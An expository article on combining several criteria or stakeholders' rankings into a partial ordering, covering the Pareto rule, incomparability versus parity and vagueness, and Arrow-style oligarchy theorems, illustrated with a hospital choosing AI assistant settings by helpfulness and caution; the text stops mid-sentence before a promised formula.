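# Combining several objectives or stakeholders' rankings into a partial ordering

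## Several criteria, one ranking with gaps

Preference aggregation means combining several rankings of the same options into one. The rankings may come from people, such as voters in an election, or from criteria, such as the price and size of a flat. Most methods are meant to produce a complete ranking, in which any two options are either ordered or tied. A partial ordering may leave some pairs unranked, usually where the original rankings disagree.

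In *Aggregating partially ordered preferences*, Pini, Rossi and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a cheap but large flat. An 80-square-metre flat at 100,000 euros is larger but more expensive than a 50-square-metre flat at 60,000 euros. Until the buyer has some view of what an extra square metre is worth, neither flat ranks above the other, and the buyer can record the pair as incomparable. Similarly, if half the members of a group prefer one option and half prefer the other, Pini and colleagues suggest that leaving the two unranked may be the best way to settle the conflict.

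Economists arrived at such orderings by dropping the axiom of completeness, which says that, given any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The axiom is part of the standard theory of choice under risk, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, built a parallel theory without it, doubting that real people satisfy the axiom or that they must do so to be rational. In one of the paper's examples, a person prefers a cup of cocoa to a gamble with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, prefers the gamble when the chances are swapped, and declines to name the exact odds at which the two become equally attractive.

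Amartya Sen applied the idea to collective welfare. In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (1970), he observed that economists had considered only two extreme cases, in which one person's welfare is either fully comparable with another's or not comparable at all. Sen worked out the intermediate cases, where only some judgments about total welfare are possible. Economists often call the resulting relation a quasi-ordering, as in the title of Sen's chapter *Aggregation Quasi-Orderings* (1970). It is also called a preorder.

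### Criteria in place of people

Rankings from people and rankings from criteria differ little formally. Bouyssou, Marchant and Perny note in *Social Choice Theory and Multicriteria Decision Aiding* that replacing "candidate" and "voter" with "action" and "criterion" turns a problem about elections into one about evaluation. Definitions and proofs carry over. Arrow's theorem also carries over where its conditions make sense for criteria. It shows that no method of producing complete rankings of three or more options can meet a few modest-looking conditions all at once.

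The most practical difference between voters and criteria is that voters can misreport their preferences. Bouyssou and colleagues describe 21 voters choosing among four candidates, with a runoff between the two who get the most first-round votes. Ten voters rank the candidates b, a, c, d; six rank them c, a, d, b; five rank them a, d, b, c. If everyone votes sincerely, b and c reach the runoff and b wins by 15 votes to 6. The six voters who put b last can prevent this by voting for a in the first round, giving it an outright majority of 11 votes. A criterion such as the price of a flat does not change because somebody dislikes the likely result, although the people who score the options can misreport too.

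People, unlike criteria, also have claims to fair treatment. A voting rule should normally give the same result if two voters exchange ballots, a condition known as anonymity. Bouyssou and colleagues regard this condition as irrelevant to criteria as soon as some criteria matter more than others, and Tsoukiàs, in *Multiple Criteria Decision Analysis*, likewise contrasts the equal importance of voters with the variable importance of criteria. Some notions of fairness don't apply to criteria at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) relates an example by the economist Marc Fleurbaey in which Ann has ten apples and two oranges and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. The division is free of envy if each is at least as happy with their own basket as they would be with the other's. This test can't be applied to criteria such as price and size, because they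 don't receive shares of anything.

Two smaller differences between voters and criteria affect how far results about voting apply to criteria. First, a person could have ranked the same options differently, but the philosopher Susan Hurley argued that a moral criterion can rank them in only one way. If she is right, it is odd to require a rule for weighing moral criteria to work for every conceivable combination of rankings, as Arrow's theorem does. Second, someone weighing criteria may already be sure about a few overall comparisons, and Bouyssou and colleagues note that analysts use such judgements to set the parameters of their methods. An election has no equivalent, because there is no overall preference to consult before people vote.

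### Five settings for a hospital assistant

Suppose a hospital must choose a setting for an AI assistant that answers patients' questions. Its staff have scored five settings from 0 to 10 for helpfulness and for caution. Under setting A, the assistant answers nearly every question itself. Under C, it passes most of them to a nurse, and the other three settings lie in between. The two sets of scores could just as well come from two people, such as a patients' representative and a safety officer.

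| Setting | Helpfulness | Caution | Ranked above | Unranked against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | – | B, C, D, E |
| B | 7 | 6 | D | A, C, E |
| C | 4 | 8 | – | A, B, D, E |
| D | 6 | 5 | – | A, C, E |
| E | 5 | 6.5 | – | A, B, C, D |

One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The five options form ten pairs, and dominance ranks only B over D, because B is both more helpful and more cautious. In each of the other nine pairs, the more helpful option is less cautious.

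The table follows the *Pareto rule*, which ranks one option at least as high as another exactly when every criterion does, and otherwise leaves the pair unranked. Write x ≽ y for "x is at least as good as y". A *partial ordering* is any relation of this kind with two properties. It is reflexive, so that x ≽ x for every option, and it is transitive, so that x ≽ y and y ≽ z together imply x ≽ z. The Pareto rule always yields such a relation: if x scores at least as high as y on every criterion, and y at least as high as z, then x scores at least as high as z on every criterion too. Any two options then stand in one of three relations:

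- One is preferred to the other: x ≽ y but not y ≽ x.
- They *tie*, which economists call indifference: x ≽ y and y ≽ x.
- They are *unranked*, or incomparable: neither x ≽ y nor y ≽ x.

A *complete ranking* is a partial ordering in which no pair is unranked. (Mathematicians often reserve "partial order" for relations without ties between different options. The usage here admits ties.)

The Pareto rule uses only the order of the scores on each criterion, so the hospital could double or square every caution score and B over D would still be the only ranked pair. This is a large advantage when the scores come from different people, because nobody has to decide whether one person's 7 means the same as another's. The example also shows that the lack of a common unit does not by itself create a gap, since B beats D without any exchange rate between helpfulness and caution. Sen (2016), in *Reason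 and Justice*, gives the example of a person who loves bananas and hates apples, and who can choose between them without first finding a unit that measures both.

Being unranked is not transitive. D is unranked against E, and E is unranked against B, yet B beats D. Unlike ties, therefore, unranked pairs do not sort the options into groups of equals.

### Maximal options and best options

An option is *maximal* if no available option is preferred to it. It is *best* if it is at least as good as every available option. A best option is always maximal, but an option can be maximal without being best. In Sen's simplest example, x and y are the only options and are unranked against each other, so both are maximal and neither is best.

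The hospital is in the same position with more options. A, B, C and E are maximal because no setting beats any of them on both criteria. D is not maximal because B beats it. None of the five is best. B comes closest because it beats D, but it is not at least as good as A, C or E.

In a complete ranking, maximal and best options are the same, because an option that nothing beats must be at least as good as everything else. When the ranking has gaps, a finite list of options still contains at least one maximal option but may have no best option. To find a maximal option, one can start anywhere and keep moving to an option preferred to the current one. Transitivity prevents this search from returning to an option it has left, so it must eventually stop at a maximal option. If a finite list has only one maximal option, that option is also best, because the search ends there from any starting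 point. For example, a hospital choosing only between B and D would have a best setting.

Anyone who insists on finding the best option before acting may therefore wait forever. Sen recalls the story of Buridan's ass, a donkey that starved because it could not work out which of two haystacks was better. Either stack was better than starving, so the donkey had good reason to eat from one even though it could not identify a best one. Sen had already stressed in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) that people often have to choose even if they have not finished judging the alternatives.

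Still, being maximal is a weak reason to choose a setting. E is neither the most helpful setting nor the most cautious, and it is maximal only because no single alternative beats it on both criteria. Dominance eliminates only D, so the hospital needs another rule to choose among the remaining four.

### Why an unranked pair is not a tie

If neither of two options is better than the other, they need not be equally good. Suppose the developers improve setting A slightly on both criteria, producing A-plus, which scores 9.2 for helpfulness and 3.2 for caution. A-plus dominates A. If A and B were equally good, A-plus would also have to be better than B, since anything better than one of two equals is better than the other. But A-plus is still far less cautious than B, at 3.2 against 6, so A-plus and B remain unranked.

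If a sixth setting scored 7 and 6, exactly as B does, the two would be truly tied, and the slightest improvement to either would put it ahead. But setting A would have to gain three points of caution before it dominated B, and no gain in helpfulness could substitute for them. Treating A and B as tied also leads to contradictions. A clerk who entered "equal" for A and B, and again for A-plus and B, would have to conclude that A and A-plus are equal, although A-plus is better on both criteria.

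Philosophers use the same test on judgements of value, where no table of scores settles the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces the idea to a hint by the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954 and to a version that R. Duncan Luce presented in 1958 and credited to Howard Raiffa. The best-known case is Joseph Raz's, from 1986. A person can become a lawyer or a clarinettist, with success likely in both, and neither career seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and to Raz that seemed wrong. Ruth Chang later named this the small-improvement argument and gave it a general form:

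1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A-plus is better than A.
3. A-plus is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good either.

The third step follows from the Pareto rule and the scores in the hospital example, but it rests on a judgement in the example of the two careers. Some philosophers reply that one career may be better even if no one can know it.

### The price of filling a gap

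A *completion* of a partial ordering is a complete ranking that keeps every comparison already made and fills in the rest. The hospital's five settings can be ranked in 120 ways without ties. Half of those rankings put B above D, so there are 60 completions without ties, and more with them.

Adding up the scores is one way to pick a completion. If a point of caution counts the same as a point of helpfulness, B comes first with 13, A and C tie on 12, E has 11.5 and D has 11. If caution counts double, C comes first. If helpfulness counts double, A does. B stays above D each time, but the winner depends entirely on the exchange rate, and nothing in the table fixes that rate. (A range of rates would fill some gaps and leave others.)

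The Pareto rule leaves a pair unranked only when the criteria conflict, so any judgement about how the two compare will contradict at least one criterion or person. Ranking B above A assumes that three points of caution outweigh two of helpfulness, and a patients' representative who cares only about helpfulness will object. Ranking A above B overrides the safety officer. Declaring a tie contradicts both of them, because each thinks one of the two settings is better.

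Refusing to override anyone has a drawback too, and it grows with the number of rankings. A further criterion can break an agreement but can never put an unranked pair in order. If the hospital also scored the settings for speed, and D turned out faster than B, it would lose its only comparison, leaving all ten pairs unranked and all five settings maximal. As a rough guide, suppose that each of n criteria orders two options by an independent coin toss. The chance that they all agree is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, which is one half for two criteria, one in eight for four, and one in 512 for ten. Real criteria and people are rarely so independent, and where they tend to agree, the chance of unanimity is much higher. But a hospital that consulted ten departments with unrelated concerns, and accepted only unanimous comparisons, could expect to keep almost every setting on its list.

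## What an unranked pair can mean

The Pareto rule leaves a pair unranked whenever one criterion favours the first option and another favours the second. People are also sometimes unable to rank two options after weighing every criterion they can think of, but in that case it is less clear why. One option may be better without anyone having worked out which, or there may be nothing to work out. Philosophers have developed four main interpretations, which lead to different advice.

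In *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* (2014), Elson compares a job in philosophy with banking jobs at different salaries. The philosophy job is clearly better than a banking job at $10,000 a year and clearly worse than one at $1 million. For many salaries in between, neither job seems better. Suppose $150,000 is one of these salaries, and that the banking job would still not seem better at $151,000. By the small-improvement test, the two jobs do not seem equally good either.

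| Reading | The two jobs at $150,000 | Advice to the chooser |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | One is better, or they are exactly equal, but the chooser does not know which | Find out more |
| Vagueness | It is indeterminate which is better | Allow several exact rankings |
| Incommensurability | Neither is better, and they are not equal | Keep the gap and pick either |
| Parity | Neither is better, and they are not equal, but they are still comparable | Commit to one |

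### An answer nobody has found yet

If the gap is only missing information, there is an exact salary at which the banking job overtakes the philosophy job, and the chooser does not know it. Many gaps are obviously of this kind. A patient may be unable to rank two treatments only because nobody has told her how often each causes side effects. Some philosophers think every gap is of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on incommensurable values mentions one argument for this view, from the logic of comparison: if a quality comes in degrees, one of any two things must have at least as much of it as the other.

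Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, objects that ignorance cannot explain every hard case. Someone who has just tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea may find that neither tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would still not taste better than the coffee. She has all the relevant facts and is the best judge of which she likes more. The objection is weaker for careers, because people can be wrong about which career would suit them. For cases like this, where people can be wrong, Chang imagines a hiring committee that has studied two philosophers' work thoroughly and concludes that neither shows more talent. Anyone who thinks the committee is mistaken needs to explain why careful judges keep making the same mistake. This argument does not refute the missing-information reading, but it suggests checking whether people can rank two options once they have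 every fact they asked for. If they still cannot, collecting more facts is unlikely to help.

When information really is missing, a systematic approach is to consider every consistent way of filling in the comparisons that nobody has yet reported. An option is a *possible winner* if it wins in at least one of these completions, and a *necessary winner* if it wins in all of them. When the overall ranking is itself partial, "winning" means being maximal. Konczak and Lang introduced this method in 2005 for voters with complete rankings. Pini, Rossi and colleagues extended it to voters whose rankings may be partial in *Computing possible and necessary winners from incomplete partially-ordered preferences*.

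Suppose, for example, that the hospital's safety officer has compared every pair of settings except B and D. The patients' representative puts B above D. The officer's missing answer could turn out in four ways:

- The officer prefers B, or finds B and D equally cautious. B then dominates D, and D is not maximal.
- The officer prefers D, or finds the two incomparable. The Pareto rule then leaves the pair unranked, and D is maximal.

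A, B, C and E are maximal whatever the officer says, so they are necessary winners, while D is only a possible winner. One question about B and D would settle whether D wins. Pini and colleagues point out that, in general, the questions can stop once every possible winner is also a necessary winner. Until then, the questions need only compare pairs of possible winners, because every other option has already been ruled out.

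Finding the two sets can take a lot of computing. In *Incompleteness and Incomparability in Preference Aggregation*, Pini, Rossi and colleagues studied the single transferable vote, which eliminates the least popular candidate in each round and passes those votes on. Under this rule, deciding whether a candidate is a possible winner is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is efficient in every large case. It is NP-hard even to produce a list of possible winners that is guaranteed to be less than ten times as long as it should be. The task is much easier if the rule compares each pair of options separately and never penalises an option for rising in someone's ranking. The Pareto rule meets both conditions. It is then enough to test two extremes for each pair, one in which everybody with a missing comparison prefers the first option and one in which they all prefer the second.

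All this assumes that the missing ranking exists. It may not, so Pini and colleagues use one symbol for a pair whose relation is unknown and another for a pair that somebody regards as incomparable, such as a biography and a novel. Terzopoulou and Endriss, in *Aggregating Incomplete Pairwise Preferences by Weight*, likewise consider possible winners reasonable when voters have complete preferences that nobody has fully collected, but not when the preferences themselves have gaps. One of their examples is a person who cannot rank a newspaper's app against an email app because the two serve completely different purposes.

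One harm that can come from treating a real gap as an unknown is wasted effort. Suppose one of three voters prefers x to y, and the other two have thought about it and cannot rank them. A clerk who records their answers as unknown must allow that y could still win by two votes to one, so x is not a necessary winner. The clerk then goes back to the two voters, who can only repeat themselves or make something up. If the clerk instead records two real gaps, the count can be one preference for x and none for y, and x wins. Terzopoulou and Endriss study a rule of this kind, which gives every reported comparison the same weight.

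The other harm is false certainty. Every complete ranking that puts the banking job at $151,000 above the same job at $150,000 must also put either the better-paid banking job above the philosophy job or the philosophy job above the worse-paid banking job. Someone who reasons only from completions will therefore be sure that at least one of these comparisons is true, even though both are false if the jobs are incommensurable.

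### Vagueness and the collapsing argument

The philosopher John Broome keeps the completions but gives up the idea that one of them is correct. In Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022), he compares "better" with "redder". Pure red is redder than a reddish orange, and a bluish purple is not, but for some purples in between there is no definite answer. Each exact way of drawing the line is a *sharpening*, and a statement is definitely true only if it is true on every sharpening. One sharpening of "better job" might make a banking job better than a philosophy job once it pays more than $120,000, and another only once it pays more than $180,000. At $150,000 the banking job is better on the first sharpening and worse on the second, so it is neither true nor false that it is better. On this view a person may reasonably choose any option that is best on at least one sharpening.

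In Joseph Raz's example, the best-known case of the small-improvement test, a person chooses between working as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Raz thinks it is definitely true that neither job is better and that they are not equal. The person can use reason to check that both are worth choosing, but the choice between them is then up to their will. Isaac Levi also leaves the pair unranked, but he describes the conflict between the values as unresolved and, as Chang reports, treats "better", "worse" and "equal" each as still admissible.

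Broome has argued that incommensurability of Raz's kind cannot exist alongside vagueness. Elson sets out the argument with the two jobs:

1. Suppose there is a zone of banking salaries for which it is false that either job is better, and false that they are equal.
2. The zone has vague edges. Near the top, say at $300,000, it is indeterminate whether the banking job is still in the zone or already better than the philosophy job.
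3. Either way, the banking job is not worse. So it is false that the philosophy job is better, but not false that the banking job is better.
4. *The collapsing principle*: if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y.
5. So the banking job at $300,000 is simply better, and it was not on a vague edge after all.

The same reasoning rules out vagueness at both edges of the zone, so anyone who believes in the zone must accept that it begins at one exact dollar and ends at another. Broome finds this incredible and concludes that there is no zone, only vagueness about which job is better. The collapsing principle has some appeal because a job that is certainly not worse than another, and may be better, has the stronger claim, and it is odd to deny that this makes it better.

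Erik Carlson replied with the example of two philosophers, Alf and Beth, who are equally able except that Alf has slightly more rhetorical skill. If it is indeterminate whether rhetorical skill makes someone a better philosopher, then Beth is not better than Alf, but it is indeterminate whether Alf is better than Beth. Broome answered that the principle rules out such indeterminacy, and that Carlson had assumed what was in dispute.

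Elson's own counterexample is harder to dismiss. One group contains ten tall men, a second contains ten tall men and one who is borderline tall, and a third contains eleven tall men. The second group certainly has at least as many tall men as the first and may have more, so the principle implies that it has more. That is true only if the borderline man is tall. By the same reasoning, the third group has more tall men than the second, but that is true only if he is not tall, so the principle leads to a contradiction.

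Broome now accepts that the collapsing principle has exceptions. In his chapter for Andersson and Herlitz, he calls Elson's cases contrived and suggests that the principle may still hold for common comparisons. An argument against incommensurability in careers therefore needs a separate reason to think that careers are not among the exceptions. Carlson, and later Andersson and Herlitz, pointed out that a weaker principle would avoid Elson's counterexample. It concludes only that x is better than y or equally good, which is still enough to exclude the zone, but Broome sees no independent reason to believe it. Rabinowicz's *Incommensurability and vagueness* (2009) gives a formal model in which vagueness and incommensurability coexist.

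The vagueness reading can be defended without the collapsing argument. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness* (2017), Elson defends it by arguing that it can explain most of the puzzling features of these cases. It also assumes little that is new, since everyone has to accept some vagueness anyway.

Chang has a different objection, about how people settle borderline cases. Suppose Jack and Jill must each sort people into "bald" and "not bald". Herbert is borderline, so each tosses a coin, and they put him in different groups. They don't really disagree, because either answer was acceptable. Now suppose they must say which of two careers is better. They could each toss a coin to pick an answer, but that wouldn't settle the question, and if their answers differed they would have something to argue about. A defender of vagueness can reply that value words, unlike "bald", are always open to argument.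 Chang responds that this would be a new kind of vagueness, which its defenders have yet to explain.

### Parity and the chaining argument

Chang instead proposes that the two jobs are *on a par*, which is meant to be a fourth way of being comparable, in addition to better, worse and equal. She compares people who recognise only those three relations with someone who recognises only "better" and "worse". That person would have to call two equally good things incomparable, overlooking a relation that the rest of us find obvious.

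Her main argument is the *chaining argument*. Her own example starts with Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems the more creative, and runs through a series of ever less creative sculptors to one called Talentlessi, who is plainly less creative than Mozart. With the two jobs, it goes as follows:

1. Neither the philosophy job nor the banking job at $150,000 is better, and they are not equally good.
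2. A series of small pay cuts, with nothing else changed, leads from the banking job at $150,000 to the one at $10,000. That job is comparable with the philosophy job, because it is clearly worse.
3. When two things are very different, a small change to one of them in a single respect cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one.
4. Reversing the pay cuts one at a time therefore preserves comparability all the way back to $150,000.
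5. The two jobs are comparable, but none of the three usual relations holds between them. So there must be a fourth.

Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, disputes the third step. He gives one career 10 points for salary and 5 for working environment, and another career 5 and 10. The series starts with a poor version of the first career, which scores 1 and 5. This is worse than the second career on both counts, so ranking it requires no exchange rate between salary and environment. The salary then rises in small steps. Once it passes 5, the first career is better on salary but worse on environment, and comparing the two careers requires a trade-off. The two sides disagree about whether such trade-offs are possible, so the ranking at the start of the series is no evidence about whether the careers can be ranked at the end.

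Chang might start the series from a career that is slightly ahead on salary and far behind on environment, so that there is a trade-off from the start. Boot answers that a lead of a few cents can be ignored, so there is still no real trade-off. If the lead is large enough to matter, saying that the better environment outweighs it already assumes that the two values can be compared.

Chang applies the third step only where the considerations can be balanced against each other, because it fails under the Pareto rule. If two people's levels of well-being are 10 and 9 in one situation and 9 and 10 in another, the rule leaves the situations unranked, but raising the first person's level by one point in the second situation puts that situation ahead. Her argument therefore doesn't cover the gaps in the hospital's table as long as they come from the Pareto rule. Whether it covers careers is the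 point in dispute.

Two other critics think the step is less plausible than it looks. Andersson (2015), in *Parity and Comparability*, suggests that it begs the question, since any large difference consists of small ones. Chang has answered that she claims the step only for certain cases. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, compares the argument to the puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet a single grain is not a heap. If "comparable" is vague, each link in the chain could likewise seem sound even though the conclusion is false. Chang had anticipated this worry and replied that two things are either comparable or not, though she was not sure this was decisive. Elson thinks her defence deals with only one of the two ways vagueness could undermine the argument.

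The chaining argument is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts that salary and working conditions can be weighed against each other. Parity is a natural description of how the two jobs compare for someone who is already confident that these factors can be weighed but still cannot rank the jobs.

### Choosing twice

The readings differ most in practice when somebody faces nearly the same choice again. Broome's example is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in wartime France, who had to choose between staying with his mother and leaving to join the Free French. The same problem arises with the two jobs. On Monday a woman is offered the philosophy job and a banking job at $160,000, and she takes the first. On Tuesday the bank offers her the same position at $140,000, and she switches. Neither decision looks wrong by itself, but she now earns $20,000 less than the bank offered her on Monday.

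On the vagueness reading, Broome concludes that one of her two choices was definitely wrong, although there may be no fact about which. If a sharpening ranks the banking job at $160,000 above the philosophy job, Monday's choice was wrong. Otherwise, the philosophy job is at least as good as the banking job at $160,000, and so better than the same banking job at $140,000, which makes Tuesday's choice wrong.

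Broome counts this as an advantage of the vagueness reading. If the jobs are incommensurable in Raz's sense, the banking job stands in the same relation to the philosophy job at both salaries, and Broome finds no convincing reason to say she did anything wrong. But vagueness comes in degrees, and the banking job is closer to being better at $160,000 than at $140,000, so she had more reason to stay with philosophy on Tuesday than to choose it on Monday.

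Chang, in her own chapter for Andersson and Herlitz, draws the opposite lesson. She thinks people should be free to change direction in life, even if they lose something by it, and that they have this freedom in hard choices. When two options are on a par, a person can *commit* to one of them, for example by putting herself behind the independence that a philosophy job offers. The commitment gives her a new reason, which may make the philosophy job better for her than it was. If she committed on Monday, switching on Tuesday may well be a mistake. If she instead *drifted* into the job, taking it for some reason in its favour without committing herself, she is still free to switch.

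Boot doubts that parity guides the choice any better than incomparability does. Before a person choosing between two jobs commits to one, her reasons for it do not outweigh her reasons for the other, so her will has to decide, as Raz said. Chang agrees that reasons do not dictate the commitment, but she adds an explanation of how one choice can bear on the next.

Chang's idea is harder to apply to an institution. Her examples are mostly of people deciding about their own lives, whereas a hospital that committed itself to caution would do so on behalf of its patients. A patients' representative who preferred setting A could reasonably ask what gave the hospital the right to create that reason for them.

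## Whether leaving gaps escapes Arrow's theorem

The Pareto rule gave the hospital one ranked pair out of ten, so the hospital has reason to look for a rule that ranks more. Kenneth Arrow showed around 1950 how few such rules there are. Earlier writers on voting had taken particular rules and studied their faults. Arrow, then still a graduate student, started from properties that a good rule should have and asked which rules have them. In the form that is now standard, his theorem has five conditions:

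- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings (*unlimited domain*).
- Its result is always a complete ranking, possibly with ties.
- If everyone strictly prefers x to y, it puts x above y (the *weak Pareto principle*).
- Its ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank those two options (*independence of irrelevant alternatives*).
- Nobody is a *dictator*, meaning a person whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else prefers.

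Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how two familiar rules fail. One is majority voting on each pair, which does not always produce a ranking. If three people rank three options as a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b, then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two votes to one.

The Borda count, which gives points for each place in a person's ranking, always produces a ranking but violates independence. Suppose one voter ranks four candidates a, b, c, d and two voters rank them b, a, c, d. With four points for a first place, three for a second and so on, b leads a by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves b to the bottom, b drops to 9 points and a takes the lead, although every voter still ranks a and b in the same order as before.

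### Giving up only completeness

Arrow thought completeness hard to deny because it "simply requires that some social choice be made from any environment". *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (Holliday and Kelley, 2022) answers that a choice requires only a maximal option, meaning one that no other option is ranked above, and a finite list always has one even when the ranking has gaps.

Arrow also wanted the final choice not to depend on the path taken to it. Suppose the hospital splits its settings into batches, keeps the maximal ones in each batch, and then compares the survivors. If the batches are {A, D} and {B, C, E}, the first round eliminates nothing and the second eliminates D. If the batches are {B, D} and {A, C, E}, the first round eliminates D. Either way, A, B, C and E remain. Charles Plott showed in 1973 that transitive strict preference, which every partial ordering has, is enough for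 this kind of consistency. It does not need a complete ranking with transitive ties.

Puppe and Tasnádi (2025), in *Aggregating Incomplete Lists*, keep completeness because a choice has to be made in the end. They argue that if one had to choose from every possible shortlist, every gap would eventually have to close. But a hospital that closes the gap between A and B by tossing a coin hasn't learned which is better, and it may prefer to know that the rankings did not settle the matter.

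The Pareto rule meets all of Arrow's conditions except completeness. It works for any combination of rankings, and its result is always transitive. It respects unanimity by definition, and how it ranks two options doesn't depend on any third. It has no dictator when there are at least two people, because one person's preference for x over y doesn't prevail if someone else prefers y. Pini and colleagues proved that this remains true when people's own rankings have gaps.

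Under the Pareto rule, though, everyone has a veto. If the safety officer thinks B is more cautious than A, the hospital cannot rank A above B, whatever anyone else says. Pini and colleagues call anyone with this veto a *weak dictator*. This raises the question of whether another rule could meet the same conditions without giving anyone a veto.

### Why somebody always holds a veto

Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, proved that no such rule exists. The theorem covers a finite number of people, each with a complete ranking of at least three options. The overall ranking must be transitive but may have gaps, and the rule must satisfy unlimited domain, independence and the weak Pareto principle.

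A group is *decisive* if, for any two options x and y, the overall ranking puts x above y whenever everyone in the group strictly prefers x to y, whatever others prefer. The proof involves looking for the smallest decisive group.

1. The weak Pareto principle makes the whole population a decisive group. The population is finite, so some decisive group has the fewest members. Call it G.
2. A group that can win one pair against everyone else can win every pair. Suppose that x comes out above y when the group's members all prefer x and everyone else prefers y. Now let the members rank x, y, z in that order, and let everyone else put y above both x and z. The group wins x over y, and everyone prefers y to z, so x is above z by transitivity. Nothing was assumed about how the others rank x against z. By independence, the group therefore gets x above z whatever the others think of those two. Similar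 steps cover the remaining pairs.
3. Suppose that some members of G strictly prefer x to y and other members do not. Take a third option, w, and consider these rankings:

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Members of G who prefer x to y | x, then w, then y |
| Members of G who prefer y to x | y, then x, then w |
| Members of G who are indifferent | x and y tied, then w |
| Everyone outside G | w above y, with x anywhere |

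4. Every member of G prefers x to w. Since G is decisive, x is above w overall.
5. Suppose the overall ranking put y at least as high as x. Then y would also be above w, by transitivity. But the only people who prefer y to w are the members of G in the second and third rows. They would have won a pair against everyone else, so by step 2 they would be a decisive group. They are fewer than G, which was supposed to be the smallest.
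6. So y is not at least as high as x. By independence, the position of w makes no difference to this. A single member of G who strictly prefers x to y can therefore always stop y from ranking above x or level with it.

If one member of G prefers x and another prefers y, each blocks the other's preference, so the pair is unranked. Weymark calls such a group an *oligarchy*. There can be only one, because if there were two, somebody would belong to one but not the other and could veto a comparison that the other group had the power to settle.

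Arrow's theorem now follows. A complete ranking has no unranked pairs, so G cannot contain two people who might disagree. G therefore has only one member, who is a dictator.

Allowing gaps thus lets several people share power, but only as an oligarchy in which each member holds a veto. If the hospital listens to a patients' representative and a safety officer, then one of them is a dictator or both hold vetoes. If it adds a third person, there are seven possible oligarchies: each person alone, each of the three pairs, and all three together. With n people there are 2ⁿ − 1.

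### What singles out the Pareto rule

If the rule treats everyone alike, so that exchanging two people's rankings never changes the result, the oligarchy must include everyone. Weymark then adds a slightly stronger form of the Pareto principle. If everyone finds x at least as good as y, then x ranks at least as high as y overall. If at least one of them also strictly prefers x, then x ranks strictly higher.

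Only the Pareto rule meets all these conditions. If a rule that meets them ranks x at least as high as y, then nobody strictly prefers y, because that person would have vetoed the ranking, so everyone finds x at least as good as y. Conversely, if everyone finds x at least as good as y, the stronger Pareto principle requires the rule to rank x at least as high. A different rule that still produces a partial ordering must violate unlimited domain, independence, the stronger Pareto principle or equal treatment.

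Equal treatment is the easiest of these to drop when the rankings come from criteria, because some criteria matter more than others. The hospital might give vetoes to helpfulness and caution and use speed only to separate settings that tie on both. B would then stay above D even if D were faster, whereas a veto for speed would leave the two unranked. Pini and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which the rule goes down a fixed list of people and follows the first who is not indifferent between the two options. The first person on the list is a dictator, although the others still decide any pair the first person is indifferent between.

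Using exact scores instead of only their order does not by itself escape Arrow's theorem. Weymark notes that the theorem still holds when each person's scores measure strength of preference, as long as nobody can compare one person's units with another's. A two-point difference between two options means little without knowing how large two points are on that person's scale. Finding that out requires looking at at least a third option, which the independence condition forbids. Exchange rates between people's scales would supply this information.

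### Calling every disagreement a tie

Sen had earlier studied the *Pareto extension rule*, which puts x above y in the same cases as the Pareto rule but ties them wherever the Pareto rule leaves a gap, so its rankings are always complete. For the hospital's settings, it ranks B above D and ties the other nine pairs.

These ties are not transitive, since B ties with E and E ties with D, yet B is above D. Only strict preference remains transitive. Sen showed that when the result must be complete and its strict preferences transitive, only the Pareto extension rule satisfies unlimited domain, independence, the stronger Pareto principle and equal treatment. Weymark's characterisation of the Pareto rule uses the same four conditions and differs only in the properties the result must have.

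In 1969, Allan Gibbard had found the corresponding oligarchies for overall rankings that are complete but in which only strict preference has to be transitive. Some group is again decisive, and each of its members can block a strict ranking.

| Requirement on the result | Who holds power | If two of them disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and transitive (Arrow) | One dictator | This cannot happen |
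| Complete, strict preference transitive (Gibbard) | A group with vetoes | The pair is tied |
| Transitive, gaps allowed (Weymark) | A group with vetoes | The pair is unranked |

The choice between the last two rows often has no effect on which options survive. Weymark points out that both kinds of oligarchy give the same maximal options if nobody is indifferent between any two options. For the hospital these are A, B, C and E. But the Pareto extension rule also makes all four *best*, since it ranks each at least as good as every other setting. A hospital that believed this could reasonably choose among them by lottery. Holliday and Kelley suggest that if the pairs are unranked, the hospital may have reason to deliberate further before resorting to a lottery.

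Relaxing transitivity further does not make a complete ranking usable. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, proved that a rule that meets Arrow's other conditions can produce an intransitive cycle that includes every option. The Pareto extension rule already produces such a cycle for the hospital's settings, partly through ties: B is above D, D ties with A, A with C, C with E, and E with B. Such a cycle cannot be used to order the settings from better to worse.

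### How many pairs the vetoes leave ranked

Weymark describes a trade-off between spreading authority widely and ranking as many pairs as possible. In a simple model for measuring this trade-off, each of k veto holders ranks the options in a random order, independently of the others. *Linear Extensions and Comparable Pairs in Partial Orders* (2016) calls the pairs on which all k orders agree a random k-dimensional partial order. The chance that all k agree about a given pair is 2 × (1/2)ᵏ, or 2¹⁻ᵏ, as with the coin tosses earlier.

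A second measure of the cost is the number of maximal options, which is how many the chooser still has to deal with. *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples* (2009) gives a formula that builds up the average one criterion at a time:

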